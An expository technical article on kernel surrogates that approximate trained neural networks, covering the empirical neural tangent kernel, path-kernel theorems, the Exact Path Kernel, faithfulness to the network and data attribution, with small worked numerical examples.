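# Kernels that approximate a trained neural network's predictions: how they are built and how faithful they are

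## What a kernel surrogate is and what it is meant to match

A trained neural network is a function with many parameters, sometimes billions. Parameters are numbers that training adjusts until the function's outputs are close to the known answers for a set of examples. The network computes a prediction through many layers of arithmetic on these parameters, but that arithmetic does not show which training examples mattered for the prediction.

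A kernel surrogate is a second model that approximates the predictions of one trained network. Its prediction is a sum with one term per training example, and each term is a weight multiplied by a score for how similar that example is to the new input. A person can therefore see how much each training example contributed to a prediction. In *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018) used this to examine why an image classifier had labelled an antelope as a deer. The terms that lowered the score for "antelope" the most came from training images that showed an antelope beside another animal but were labelled as the other animal.

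Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, split a kernel surrogate's score for each class among the training examples. Training example $i$ contributes $W_{c,i}K(x,x_i)+b_c/N$ to the score of class $c$, where $K(x,x_i)$ is its similarity to the input $x$, $W_{c,i}$ is its weight for that class, $b_c$ is a constant and $N$ is the number of training examples. These contributions add up exactly to the surrogate's score. Assigning shares of a prediction to training examples is called data attribution, and the shares explain the network only to the extent that the surrogate matches it.

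Surrogates are older than this use of kernels. The usual kind is a small decision tree or rule list that copies a "teacher" model and is simple enough to read whole, as the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes. A kernel surrogate is not small in that sense, since it can have as many terms as the training set has examples, and Engel and colleagues found no case in which a handful of terms dominated. What it offers is the additive form. (The name also has a separate use: in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026), the surrogate's input is the choice of training data or tasks, and its output is the performance that results.)

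### Kernels and kernel machines

A kernel is a function $K(x,x')$ that takes two inputs and returns a similarity score. It has to be symmetric, and it has to be positive semi-definite: for any inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and any numbers $c_1,\dots,c_n$, the sum $\sum_{i,j}c_ic_jK(x_i,x_j)$ must not be negative. These conditions guarantee that each input has a feature vector $\phi(x)$, possibly a very long one, such that

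$$K(x,x')=\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x').$$

Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, give two familiar examples. The linear kernel is the inner product of the inputs. The Gaussian (RBF) kernel decreases with the distance between them, so the training examples nearest to a new input dominate the prediction. The Gram matrix, written $\mathbf K$ below, contains the kernel values for all pairs of examples in a dataset, so it has $N\times N$ entries for $N$ examples.

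A kernel machine is a model of the form

$$f(x)=b+\sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_iK(x,x_i),$$

with a constant $b$ and one weight $\alpha_i$ per training example. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, allows a further nonlinear function around the whole sum, which classifiers need. Substituting the feature vectors turns the sum into $\big(\sum_i\alpha_i\phi(x_i)\big)\cdot\phi(x)$, so a kernel machine is a linear model in the features. The converse matters just as much. Qadeer, Engel and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient kernel surrogates for neural network-based regression*, show that the best linear fit in the features always has an equivalent that is a weighted sum over training examples, a consequence of what the kernel literature calls the representer theorem. Insisting on a sum over examples therefore costs nothing in quality of fit.

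Two ways of choosing the weights recur in this literature. Kernel ridge regression fits numerical targets $y_i$ by least squares, with a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on large solutions. Leaving out the constant $b$, it solves

$$\min_\alpha\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(y_i-\sum_{j=1}^{N}\alpha_jK(x_i,x_j)\Big)^2+\lambda\,\alpha^\top\mathbf K\alpha,\qquad\text{with solution}\quad \alpha=(\mathbf K+\lambda I)^{-1}y.$$

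With $\lambda=0$ this is plain kernel regression, the version that Qadeer and colleagues analyse. Kernel logistic regression is for classes. With two classes labelled 0 and 1, the model gives the probability of class 1 as

$$p(x)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-\sum_j\alpha_jK(x,x_j)\big)},$$

and the weights minimize the cross-entropy $-\sum_i\big[y_i\ln p(x_i)+(1-y_i)\ln(1-p(x_i))\big]$, which punishes confident wrong answers heavily. No closed formula exists here, so an optimizer has to search for the weights. For more than two classes, Engel and colleagues give each class its own row of weights and convert the resulting scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and rescales them to sum to one.

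### Kernels taken from a network

So far the kernel could be anything. To say something about a network, it has to come from that network, and the standard source is the network's gradients. The tangent features of an input $x$ are the derivatives of the network's output at $x$ with respect to every parameter, $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta)$. Their inner product is the empirical neural tangent kernel, or eNTK:

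$$K_{\mathrm{eNTK}}(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta).$$

A network with $C$ outputs has a gradient for each output, so the eNTK gives every pair of inputs a $C\times C$ block of values instead of a single number. The conjugate kernel (CK) is the inner product of the two inputs' activations in the last hidden layer. Those activations are also the derivatives of the output with respect to the last layer's weights, so the CK is one part of the eNTK, and the rest comes from the earlier layers. Computing the CK only requires running the network on both inputs.

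The two-parameter network $f(x)=a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(bx)$ illustrates all of this. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. If training ends at $a=2$, $b=1$, then for positive $x$ the network's output is $2x$, its derivative with respect to $a$ is $\mathrm{ReLU}(bx)=x$, and its derivative with respect to $b$ is $ax=2x$. The tangent features are therefore (1, 2) at $x=1$ and (3, 6) at $x=3$, and the eNTK value for the pair is $1\cdot3+2\cdot6=15$. The CK uses only the hidden unit's activations, 1 and 3, so its value is $1\cdot3=3$, and it leaves out the 12 that comes from the derivatives with respect to $b$.

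*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) interprets an entry of the eNTK as the degree to which a training step that changes the prediction on one example also changes the prediction on another. For example, if the parameters move by one hundredth of the tangent features at $x=1$, to $a=2.01$ and $b=1.02$, the output at $x=1$ rises by about 0.05, one hundredth of that input's kernel value with itself, which is 5. The output at $x=3$ rises by about 0.15, one hundredth of the kernel value between the two inputs, which is 15.

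We can fit a kernel machine, with no constant or penalty term, to the network's output at $x=1$ alone, which is 2. With the eNTK, the single weight is $2/5$, and the prediction at $x=3$ is $15\cdot2/5=6$. With the CK, the weight is $2/1$, and the prediction is $3\cdot2=6$. Both surrogates therefore reproduce the network's output of 6 at $x=3$ from one example.

This example favors the surrogates. On positive inputs, both kernels are multiples of $x\cdot x'$, so every surrogate is a straight line through the origin, as is the network. Small changes break the agreement. A ridge penalty of $\lambda=1$ lowers the predictions to 5 for the eNTK and 3 for the CK, because the same penalty has a larger effect on the kernel with smaller values. Adding a third parameter to the network, a constant added to its output and set to 0, leaves its function unchanged but increases each kernel value by 1 (Qadeer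 and colleagues include this 1 in their definition of the CK). Without any penalty, the eNTK surrogate then predicts about 5.33 at $x=3$ and the CK surrogate predicts 4. A surrogate therefore depends on how the network is parameterized and how the user fits the surrogate, as well as on the function the network computes.

### The infinite-width kernel and the kernel of a trained network

The term "neural tangent kernel" comes from Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, and much of the theory under that name concerns an object that cannot serve as a surrogate for any particular model. They studied fully connected networks with random initial parameters as the hidden layers grow infinitely wide. In a finite network the tangent kernel is random at the start and moves during training. In the limit, under smoothness conditions on the nonlinearity and a particular scaling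 of the weights, they proved that it converges to a fixed function at initialization and stays there throughout training. The limit satisfies a recursion over layers,

$$\Theta^{(L+1)}_\infty(x,x')=\Theta^{(L)}_\infty(x,x')\,\dot\Sigma^{(L+1)}(x,x')+\Sigma^{(L+1)}(x,x').$$

Here $\Sigma^{(L+1)}$ is the covariance between a randomly initialized network's outputs at the two inputs, and $\dot\Sigma^{(L+1)}$ is an analogous quantity computed with the derivative of the nonlinearity. The product is the contribution of the layers below the last, and the last term is the contribution of the last layer, which corresponds to the CK.

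A constant kernel makes training solvable. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, sketches the argument for squared error. If the parameters barely move, a first-order Taylor expansion describes each step of gradient descent, and with step size $\eta$ the output at $x$ changes by $-\eta\sum_iK(x,x_i)\,(f(x_i)-y_i)$. Applied to the training inputs themselves, the same formula multiplies the vector of training errors by $(I-\eta\mathbf K)$ at every step. Adding up all the steps gives a geometric series, and for a network whose initial output is zero the sum is

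$$f(x)=\sum_{i,j}K(x,x_i)\,(\mathbf K^{-1})_{ij}\,y_j,$$

which is kernel regression without a penalty. Researchers call this the lazy regime.

The limiting kernel depends on the network's depth, its nonlinearity and the variance of its initial parameters, but not on the training data. This makes it hard to use for explaining a particular model. Two infinitely wide networks of the same design, one trained on cats and dogs and the other on handwriting, would share the same similarity function and differ only in the weights $\alpha$. Practical networks mostly do not work like this. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) contrasts the lazy regime with a "rich" one, in which the internal representations adapt and the kernel moves towards the function to be learned.

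Lin's experiments show such a drift in a network small enough to understand completely. The network learned to add numbers modulo 29, and its known solution combines waves (Fourier features) of the two inputs and of their sum. Lin compared these waves with the leading eigenvectors of the eNTK's Gram matrix, which are its dominant patterns. One block of eigenvectors already lined up with the waves of the separate inputs before training, so that part of the kernel came from the architecture and the data format. Another block came to match the waves of the sum during training. Its overlap with them was small at first, rose as the network went from memorizing its training examples to solving new ones, and ended at 26.5 out of a possible 28, compared with 1.8 for random directions.

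The choice of kernel also affects prediction accuracy. In *Properties of the After Kernel*, Long (2021) computed the eNTK of networks before and after training and used each version in a support vector machine, a kernel machine that separates two classes by the widest possible margin. The kernel taken after training gave a much lower test error for cats against dogs with a convolutional network, and for pairs of handwritten digits with a fully connected one. For digits with the convolutional network, the initial kernel was already good, so there was little room for improvement.

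Only a kernel computed in the finite network, at stated parameter values, can describe a particular trained model, and it describes the model only at those values. The toy network's kernel value of 15, for example, would have been 6 at $a=b=1$. The physics paper *Faithful Uncertainties in ML-Based Inverse Problems* (2026) therefore treats the eNTK as a local description and recomputes it at selected stages of training. Domingos's path kernel, which adds up the tangent kernel over the whole course of training, is a separate construction. Outside the infinite-width limit, kernel regression is no longer guaranteed to match the trained network. Lin notes that realistic models are usually outside the lazy regime. The idea that regression with the eNTK still approximates them is called the "empirical NTK hypothesis". It needs evidence, and what evidence it needs depends on what "approximates" means.

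### Three things a surrogate may match

The weakest requirement is that the surrogate match the network's test accuracy, the share of unseen examples it classifies correctly. Long and several others judged kernels this way. Engel and colleagues object that accuracy does not depend on which examples a model gets right. Two classifiers that are each 90 percent accurate on 1,000 examples may make entirely different mistakes and disagree on 200 of them. A surrogate can also be more accurate than its network. For a good part of training, Long's support vector machines had clearly lower test error than the networks that supplied their kernels, and Qadeer and colleagues report that both the eNTK and the CK beat the network they came from. Higher accuracy is welcome if the aim is better predictions, but it is a defect in a description of the network, because a surrogate that is more accurate than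 its network must differ from it on some inputs.

A stricter requirement is that the surrogate agree with the network on each input. Engel and colleagues define the ideal as equality between the surrogate's class probabilities and the network's for every possible input, but settle for measuring how well the two sets of outputs correlate. The survey of surrogate models similarly distinguishes exact equivalence on all inputs from fidelity on a finite set of points, with various intermediate conditions between them. "Faithfulness" means this kind of agreement with the network, regardless of the correct labels, so a faithful surrogate repeats the network's mistakes.

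A surrogate with high fidelity to a network is not necessarily accurate on the real targets. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted surrogates to regression networks and found several that tracked the network closely but predicted the targets worse than a plain linear model trained on the data. The small part of the network's behavior that a surrogate misses can be the part that made the network more accurate than a simpler model.

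The most demanding test is whether the surrogate correctly predicts how the network's predictions change when some training examples are deleted or relabeled and the network is retrained. Data attribution scores invite this reading, since "this example contributed 0.3" sounds like a forecast of what would happen without the example. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) treats comparing models trained with and without a set of examples as the ideal, but notes that this takes a lot of computation and that additive scores ignore interactions between examples. *FrED* (2026) describes a common check, which retrains the model on many random subsets of the data and tests whether the summed scores rank the resulting outputs correctly. A less demanding test changes the weight of one example by an infinitesimal amount. *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with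 Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (2026) starts from this test, replaces the network with its linear approximation at the final parameters, and arrives at the eNTK at those parameters.

A surrogate can match a network's outputs exactly and still fail to predict how the network would change with different training data. The toy surrogates above agree with their network at every positive input. Without their one training example, they would predict 0 everywhere, whereas the network would keep its initial parameters and the outputs those give. This case is degenerate, but real networks have a less trivial version of the problem. *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a trained network's kernel, refitted to the same training sample, comes very close to the network's accuracy, but that no single fixed kernel matches how the network's accuracy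 grows with more data. New data change both a network's features and its final weighting of them, while a surrogate with a fixed kernel can only change the weighting.

### Fitting to the labels or to the network

Building a surrogate also requires choosing whether to fit its weights to the training labels or to the network's outputs on the same inputs. Suppose the label at $x=1$ in the toy example is 3, but the network outputs 2 there when training stops. A surrogate fitted to the label predicts 9 at $x=3$, while one fitted to the network's output predicts 6, which matches the network.

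Engel and colleagues fit their surrogate to the training labels, using the same training set and cross-entropy loss as the network. They don't use the network's outputs, so the network affects the surrogate only through the kernel. To explain an existing model, Yeh and colleagues instead refit to that model's own outputs. Their method requires a penalty on the last layer's weights, and they reasoned that retraining on the labels with this penalty might produce a solution that behaves differently from the model they wanted to explain.

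Whether a surrogate is fitted to the training labels or to the network's outputs affects what its agreement with the network shows. If a surrogate fitted to labels reproduces the network's predictions, including its mistakes, the kernel must have captured something of the network's behaviour, because the two otherwise share only the training data. If the surrogate was fitted to the outputs, agreement on the training inputs is partly a result of the fitting, and only new inputs test it. The outputs are still the more natural target for producing explanations. The two targets coincide when a regression network fits its training labels exactly. In classification they usually differ, because a label gives only one class, while the network's output also shows how confident it was and which other classes came close.

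## Proofs that a trained network is a weighted sum over its training path

Instead of fitting a surrogate's weights to the labels or the network's outputs, we can use a group of theorems to derive them from the training run. Each step of gradient descent adds up contributions from the training examples, so the resulting change in any prediction is also a sum over those examples. Domingos concluded from this that every model learned by gradient descent is approximately a kernel machine. The sum over examples is sound, but whether it amounts to a kernel machine is disputed, and later authors have tried to repair that part of the argument in different ways.

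### From gradient descent to a sum over examples

Let $\ell_i$ be the loss on training example $i$, and let the total loss $L$ be the sum of all the $\ell_i$. Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ repeatedly replaces the parameters $\theta$ by $\theta-\eta\nabla L(\theta)$. Domingos takes the limit of infinitely small steps, in which the parameters follow a smooth curve $\theta(t)$ known as gradient flow:

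$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\nabla L(\theta(t)).$$

The proof uses the chain rule twice. The loss on example $i$ depends on the parameters only through the network's output at $x_i$, so its gradient is $\ell_i'(t)\,\nabla_\theta f(x_i;\theta(t))$, where $\ell_i'(t)$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to that output. For the squared loss $\tfrac12(f-y)^2$ this derivative is the current error, $f(x_i)-y_i$. The prediction at a new input $x$ changes only because the parameters change, so its rate of change is the inner product of $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta(t))$ with $d\theta/dt$. Putting the two together gives

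$$\frac{d}{dt}f(x;\theta(t))=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i'(t)\,K_t(x,x_i),$$

where $K_t$ is the eNTK at the parameters of time $t$. Integrating from the start of training to its end at time $T$ gives the path formula:

$$f_T(x)=f_0(x)-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\int_0^T\ell_i'(t)\,K_t(x,x_i)\,dt.$$

At every moment during training, each training example moves the prediction at $x$ in proportion to its loss derivative and its current similarity to $x$. The formula does not require wide layers or a particular architecture, and the kernel can change by any amount.

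Domingos then takes one more step to reach the shape of a kernel machine. The path kernel is $K_{\mathrm{path}}(x,x')=\int_0^TK_t(x,x')\,dt$, which is a valid kernel because sums of kernels are kernels. Multiplying and dividing each term by it gives

$$f_T(x)=f_0(x)+\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_i(x)\,K_{\mathrm{path}}(x,x_i),\qquad a_i(x)=-\frac{\int_0^T\ell_i'(t)K_t(x,x_i)\,dt}{\int_0^TK_t(x,x_i)\,dt}.$$

The weight $a_i(x)$ is an average of the negative loss derivative over training, in which moments of high similarity between $x$ and $x_i$ count for more.

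### Weights that change with the input

In a kernel machine the weights and the constant are the same for every input, but here both depend on $x$. The weights depend on it through the averaging, and the constant does because it is the untrained network's output. Domingos concedes this in a remark after the proof, but argues that the weights still play a similar role to those in an ordinary support vector machine. Courtois and colleagues find the dependence hard to interpret. Incudini, Grossi and colleagues (2022), in *The Quantum Path Kernel*, explicitly write the weights and the constant as functions of the input when they extend the theorem to quantum models.

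The objection matters because, if weights may depend on the input, any function $g$ can be written as a "kernel machine" with almost any kernel by setting $a_1(x)=g(x)/K(x,x_1)$ and all other weights to zero. Dividing by the path kernel also fails where that kernel is zero. And because the tangent kernel can be negative for some pairs of inputs, $a_i(x)$ need not behave like an average. For example, if $K_t(x,x_i)$ is 2 in the first half of training and $-1$ in the second, while the loss derivative is $-3$ and then $-1$, the "average" derivative is $(-6+1)/(2-1)=-5$, which lies outside the range of the values averaged.

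Courtois and colleagues therefore recommend stopping at the path formula, and I think little is lost. At any single moment, the rate of change of the network is a kernel machine, with weights $-\ell_i'(t)$ that do not depend on $x$. The trained network is the accumulation of these machines, but they don't combine into a single kernel machine because the loss derivatives of different examples shrink at different speeds. Data attribution doesn't need a single kernel machine, because the integral for example $i$ is that example's share, and the shares add up to the change in the prediction since initialization.

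Fitting new, constant weights to the path kernel gives an ordinary kernel machine. Incudini and colleagues used the path kernel as a standalone kernel, and it did better than the tangent kernel on a classification problem that linearized models handle badly. But a model with refitted weights is no longer guaranteed to equal the network, so its faithfulness has to be measured.

### Moving the loss derivative into the kernel

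Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine*, remove the dependence of the weights on $x$ by a different route. They train with a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|W\|^2$ on the weights $W$ of a linear last layer. Such a penalty adds $-\lambda f_t(x)$ to the rate of change of the output, so the network gradually forgets its earlier outputs. They also assume that the sign of $\ell_i'(t)$ stays the same throughout training for each example. The logistic loss satisfies this, because it always pushes the output further towards the correct class, whereas the squared loss changes sign whenever a prediction overshoots its target. With the sign fixed, only the size of the derivative varies, and Chen and colleagues put the size into the kernel:

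$$f_T(x)=e^{-\lambda T}f_0(x)-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\operatorname{sign}(\ell_i')\,\widetilde K(x,x_i),\qquad \widetilde K(x,x_i)=\int_0^Te^{-\lambda(T-t)}\,|\ell_i'(t)|\,K_t(x,x_i)\,dt.$$

Every weight is now $+1$ or $-1$, and the influence of the untrained network decays with training time. Domingos had mentioned a similar rearrangement, which puts the whole loss derivative inside the integral and makes every weight $-1$.

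Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, object that $\widetilde K$ is not symmetric, since it contains the loss derivative of its second input but not of its first. For example, if the tangent kernel between two training examples stays at 1, there is no penalty, and the absolute loss derivatives add up to 2 over training for the first example and 5 for the second, then $\widetilde K(x_1,x_2)=5$ but $\widetilde K(x_2,x_1)=2$. $\widetilde K$ is also undefined when its second input has no label. The objection is correct, but Chen and colleagues had already acknowledged in a remark that their function is a valid kernel only while $|\ell_i'|$ is constant, as it is early in training with the hinge loss of support vector machines.

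The kernel is symmetric if the formula describes the loss instead of the output. *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (2025) shows that the final loss on a labelled example $z=(x,y)$ is its initial loss plus $\sum_i-\tfrac1nK_T(z,z_i)$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. $K_T$ integrates the inner product of the two examples' loss gradients along the training path, so swapping the examples doesn't change its value, and each weight is the constant $-\tfrac1n$. However, the initial loss still varies with $z$, and the kernel compares labelled examples, so predicting the label of a new input requires trying each possible label in turn.

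### What finite steps change

All of these results assume gradient flow, but real training takes steps of finite size. Courtois and colleagues give a discrete version of the path formula. They expand the output to first order in the change of parameters at each step $k$, with step size $\eta_k$, and add the steps up. With the loss averaged over the $N$ examples, this gives

$$f_{\mathrm{final}}(x)=f_0(x)-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_k\eta_k\,\ell_{i,k}'\,K_k(x,x_i)+O\Big(\sum_k\eta_k^2\Big).$$

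The telescoping model also approximates training by adding up first-order changes. For linear regression the error term vanishes, because the output is exactly linear in the parameters and the kernel is always $x\cdot x'$. For other models, the bound may not guarantee a small error. Courtois and colleagues trained their first toy network for 10,000 steps of size 0.01, so the sum of squared step sizes is 1. The actual error may be much smaller, since parameters move less as the loss gradient shrinks, but the order of the error alone does not show this. They also say they measure how well the two sides of the formula agree, but they report results only for the network's accuracy and the kernel's neighbourhoods.

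The discrepancy appears in a single training step of the network $f(x)=w^2x$, starting at $w=1$, with loss $\tfrac12(f-y)^2$ and step size 0.1. The only training example is $x=1$ with target 3. The output is 1, so the loss derivative is $-2$, and the tangent feature is $2wx=2$. Gradient descent moves $w$ by $-0.1\cdot(-2)\cdot2=0.4$, to 1.4. The output becomes $1.4^2=1.96$, an increase of 0.96. The discrete formula uses the gradient at the start of the step for both inputs and gives $0.1\cdot2\cdot(2\cdot2)=0.80$, which is 17 percent too low. Gradient flow run for a time of 0.1 also falls short, raising the output by about 0.87.

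Two recent papers extend the approximate formulas towards realistic training. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) covers stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a random subset of examples (a mini-batch), as well as momentum, RMSprop and Adam. Momentum gives past gradients an exponentially fading influence, while RMSprop and Adam rescale the directions in which the kernel compares gradients. The formulas hold at finite step sizes with an error of order $\eta$. They describe the expected output over the random choice of batches, whereas a surrogate has to match one network trained on a particular sequence of batches. The assumptions also exclude ReLU.

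The same three researchers then derived the next term. In *Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning* (2026), they replace gradient flow with a modified equation that follows gradient descent more closely,

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\nabla L-\frac{\eta}{2}\nabla^2L\,\nabla L,$$

up to terms of order $\eta^2$. The matrix $\nabla^2L$ contains the second derivatives of the loss, and the extra term leads to a second kernel, $\nabla f(x)^\top\nabla^2L\,\nabla f(x')$, which weights each direction in parameter space by the curvature of the loss. Random batches add a further term that depends on the curvature of the network and on the sampling noise. In the one-step example, the modified equation gives an increase of about 0.99. Its error of 0.03 compares with 0.09 for plain gradient flow. The curvature term is symmetric but not always positive semi-definite, because the loss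 can curve downwards; in the example it does so for $w$ between $-1$ and 1. So the better approximation moves further away from a kernel machine in the strict sense.

### The Exact Path Kernel

Bell and colleagues obtain an exact formula for finite steps by treating the two gradients differently. During step $s$, gradient descent computes the training gradients once, at the starting parameters $\theta_s$, and then moves in a straight line to $\theta_{s+1}$. The gradient at the test input changes along that line. They therefore hold the training gradients fixed and average the test gradient over the points $\theta_s(u)=\theta_s+u(\theta_{s+1}-\theta_s)$ for $u$ from 0 to 1:

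$$f(x;\theta_{s+1})-f(x;\theta_s)=-\eta\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_{i,s}'\left(\int_0^1\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_s(u))\,du\right)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x_i;\theta_s).$$

This is the fundamental theorem of calculus applied to one straight line, with the step written as a sum over examples. In the example with $w$, the test gradient $2w$ rises from 2 to 2.8 during the step and averages 2.4. The kernel value is $2.4\cdot2=4.8$, and the predicted change is $0.1\cdot2\cdot4.8=0.96$, which matches the true change. Adding the changes over all steps gives the final output exactly.

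To make the expression a symmetric kernel, Bell and colleagues tag each input as training or test. The tag determines whether the input's feature is the fixed gradient or the moving one. They call the result the Exact Path Kernel (EPK). With this kernel, the network is exactly a sum of kernel machines, one per training step.

Reducing this sum to a single kernel machine requires loss derivatives that stay constant during training. Bell and colleagues achieve that for classifiers by changing where the network ends. They count the final log-softmax operation, which turns scores into logarithms of class probabilities, as part of the network. The cross-entropy loss on an example is then simply minus the network's output for the correct class, so its derivative is always $-1$ for that class and 0 for the others. Writing $p_c$ for the probability of class $c$ and $C$ for the number of classes,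 the formula becomes

$$\ln p_c(x)=\ln\tfrac1C+\eta\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_s\int_0^1\nabla_\theta\ln p_c(x;\theta_s(u))\cdot\nabla_\theta\ln p_{y_i}(x_i;\theta_s)\,du.$$

Every training example has the same weight $\eta$, and the changing error is now part of the features. With two classes, the gradient of $\ln p_{y_i}$ contains the factor $1-p_{y_i}$, so an example whose label the network already predicts with 99 percent confidence has its gradient scaled by 0.01. The loss of $x$ would be $-\ln p_c$ if its label were $c$, so the formula is a finite-step counterpart of the kernel for the loss described above. Moving the error into the features does not work with the squared loss, where only the sum of separate kernel machines remains.

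### What the exact result depends on

The kernel's value depends on which inputs carry the training tag. In the one-step example, the kernel value of the input $x=1$ with itself is 4 if both copies carry the tag, 4.8 if one does, and about 5.81 if neither does. Bell and colleagues note that without the tag, the same formula still reproduces the network, but the function in it is not symmetric unless, at every step, the averaged gradient equals the gradient at the start of that step.

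With tagged inputs, any model whose output is a sum $g_1(x)+\dots+g_N(x)$, with one term per training example, can be written as an exact kernel machine. Training example $i$ gets a feature vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, and a test input $x$ gets the features $(g_1(x),\dots,g_N(x))$. The inner product of the two is $g_i(x)$, so the model has a symmetric, positive semi-definite kernel and constant weights. Tagging would also turn Chen and colleagues' asymmetric function into a kernel. Being a kernel machine on tagged inputs therefore doesn't restrict a model, and the informative part of the EPK is the features it uses, which are the gradients along the actual training path.

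The formula uses the untrained network's output as the constant $b$, so that output must be the same for every input. Bell and colleagues ensure this by setting all last-layer weights to zero before training, which gives each of the $C$ classes probability $1/C$. Networks with the usual random initialization do not meet this condition, and replacing their initial output with a constant makes the representation approximate. The problem is greater for a fine-tuned network, because the model it starts from may already do most of what the final network can do.

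Bell and colleagues briefly state that the exact representation extends to stochastic gradient descent, with each sum taken over the examples in the batch. This is correct for the sum of kernel machines. But the reduction to one kernel requires each example's weight to stay constant over training, and with mini-batches the weight is 0 whenever the example is outside the current batch. One could include batch membership in the training features instead, but then two identical images with identical labels would have different features if they appeared in different batches, so the kernel would depend on the training schedule as well as the images. A varying step size doesn't cause this problem, because it multiplies every example's contribution by the same positive number at each step, and the kernel can absorb that number.

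*A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (Bell, 2024) drops most of these conditions. Its generalized version keeps the untrained network's output as a function of $x$, leaves the loss derivatives in place and omits the tag. Bell describes the result as "no longer strictly a kernel", but it still splits a prediction exactly by example and by training step, and it covers regression. This version seems better for attributing predictions, since the conditions it drops matter more for calling the result a kernel than for using it.

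As with fitted surrogates, an exact match does not show what training on different data would produce. Suppose the model $f(x)=w^2x$ from the earlier example were trained on two identical copies of its data point until the output at $x=1$ had risen by 2, to 3. Each copy's share of the rise would be 1, but training on one copy alone would still bring the output to 3. Bell's dissertation differentiates the formula with respect to a training input and calls the result an exact measure of sensitivity. This calculation misses the same kind of effect, because it keeps only the terms in which the input appears directly, whereas changing the input would also change all the later parameters on the path.

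### Numerical checks

Bell and colleagues first tested the EPK on a toy problem with 1,000 points from each of three Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions. They trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer, using the whole training set for every step, and approximated the integral within each step by evaluating the integrand at 100 points. The kernel reproduced the network's outputs to within the computer's rounding error.

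The second test used a convolutional network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, again with all the data in every step. With a single integration point per step, which corresponds to the earlier path kernels, the kernel's predictions did not match the network's. The test also compared 10 points with 200, and the match was accurate with 200. The one-step example behaves similarly. Averaging the test gradient over equally spaced points from the start of the step gives 0.80 with one point, 0.944 with 10 and 0.9592 with 200.

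Since the formula is an identity, the success with 200 points mainly confirms that the code and the integration are accurate. Domingos had expected the steps used in practice to be small enough for a good approximation, because training diverges if they are too large. The failure with one point shows that, in this network, steps small enough for training to work were still too large for the first-order formula. Both tests used small problems and full-batch training, so they don't show how many integration points a large network would need. The method also requires the parameters from every training step, which few people keep.

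### Whether the theorem limits extrapolation

Domingos concludes from the path formula that if networks match new inputs against stored training examples, their performance should fall quickly away from those examples, as it does for kernel methods in high dimensions. Domingos also doubts that deep learning discovers new representations, because gradient descent only selects features from a space that the architecture fixes in advance. Courtois and colleagues largely accept the conclusion about performance and tested it on tasks of increasing difficulty.

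The networks did well on the easy tasks. One learned to separate points on a circle of radius 1 from points inside a disc of radius 0.5. It classified all 1,024 training examples correctly and placed its boundary near radius 0.75, halfway between the two groups. The training points most similar to a given input under the normalized tangent kernel were largely the same as its nearest neighbours by ordinary distance. A second network learned to separate two halves of the plane with 99.80 percent accuracy, and most of the nearest neighbours under its kernel shared the same label.

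The harder task was to fill in a shape given its outline. A simple rule can do this by moving along each row of pixels and switching between "outside" and "inside" at every crossing of the outline. Courtois and colleagues trained a U-Net, a convolutional network that processes an image at several scales, on 10,000 outlines. The overlap between its answers and the correct shapes (shared area divided by combined area) reached 99.80 percent. The network also filled some difficult shapes it had not seen. The overlap dropped to 51 percent on a still more complicated shape, so the network had not learned the general rule.

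They also studied the problem in one dimension, using sequences of 128 zeros and ones and an architecture designed so that it could express the rule exactly. With at least eight channels, the network learned a correct solution. After training on sequences with 10 ones, it had an error of $10^{-7}$ on sequences with 20. With fewer channels, it learned the rule only when training started close to a solution calculated by hand. When they added more convolutions, the error after the same training was about $10^{-3}$ on sequences with 10 ones and $10^{-2}$ on those with 20. In a smaller task with only two ones per sequence, a network trained on 1,024 examples was correct on all 2,016 possible inputs.

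Courtois and colleagues read the failures as support for Domingos's view that a network learns by similarity, and conclude that nothing guarantees it will extrapolate. That conclusion is fair, but it does not follow that networks trained by gradient descent can only interpolate between their examples. The path formula applies equally to networks that find the rule and networks that don't, so it can't explain the difference. The U-Net also doesn't test the theorem directly, because its optimizer was more complex than plain gradient descent and its kernel required too much computation to calculate. In one-dimensional tasks with more than two ones, plain gradient descent lost precision outside the training set and switching to Adam fixed this, which suggests that the optimizer was part of the problem.

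The argument also assumes that the kernel fades with distance, as the Gaussian kernel does. Linear regression is a kernel machine with the kernel $x\cdot x'$, and if the true relationship is a straight line through the origin, a model trained on inputs between 0 and 1 predicts correctly at 1,000. Domingos makes the related point that inputs far apart in ordinary distance can be close in gradient space, and gives the peaks of a sine wave as an example. In Bell and colleagues' toy problem, the kernel's predictions became more confident with distance from the training data in most directions, which may be a fault in a classifier but doesn't fit the assumption that influence fades.

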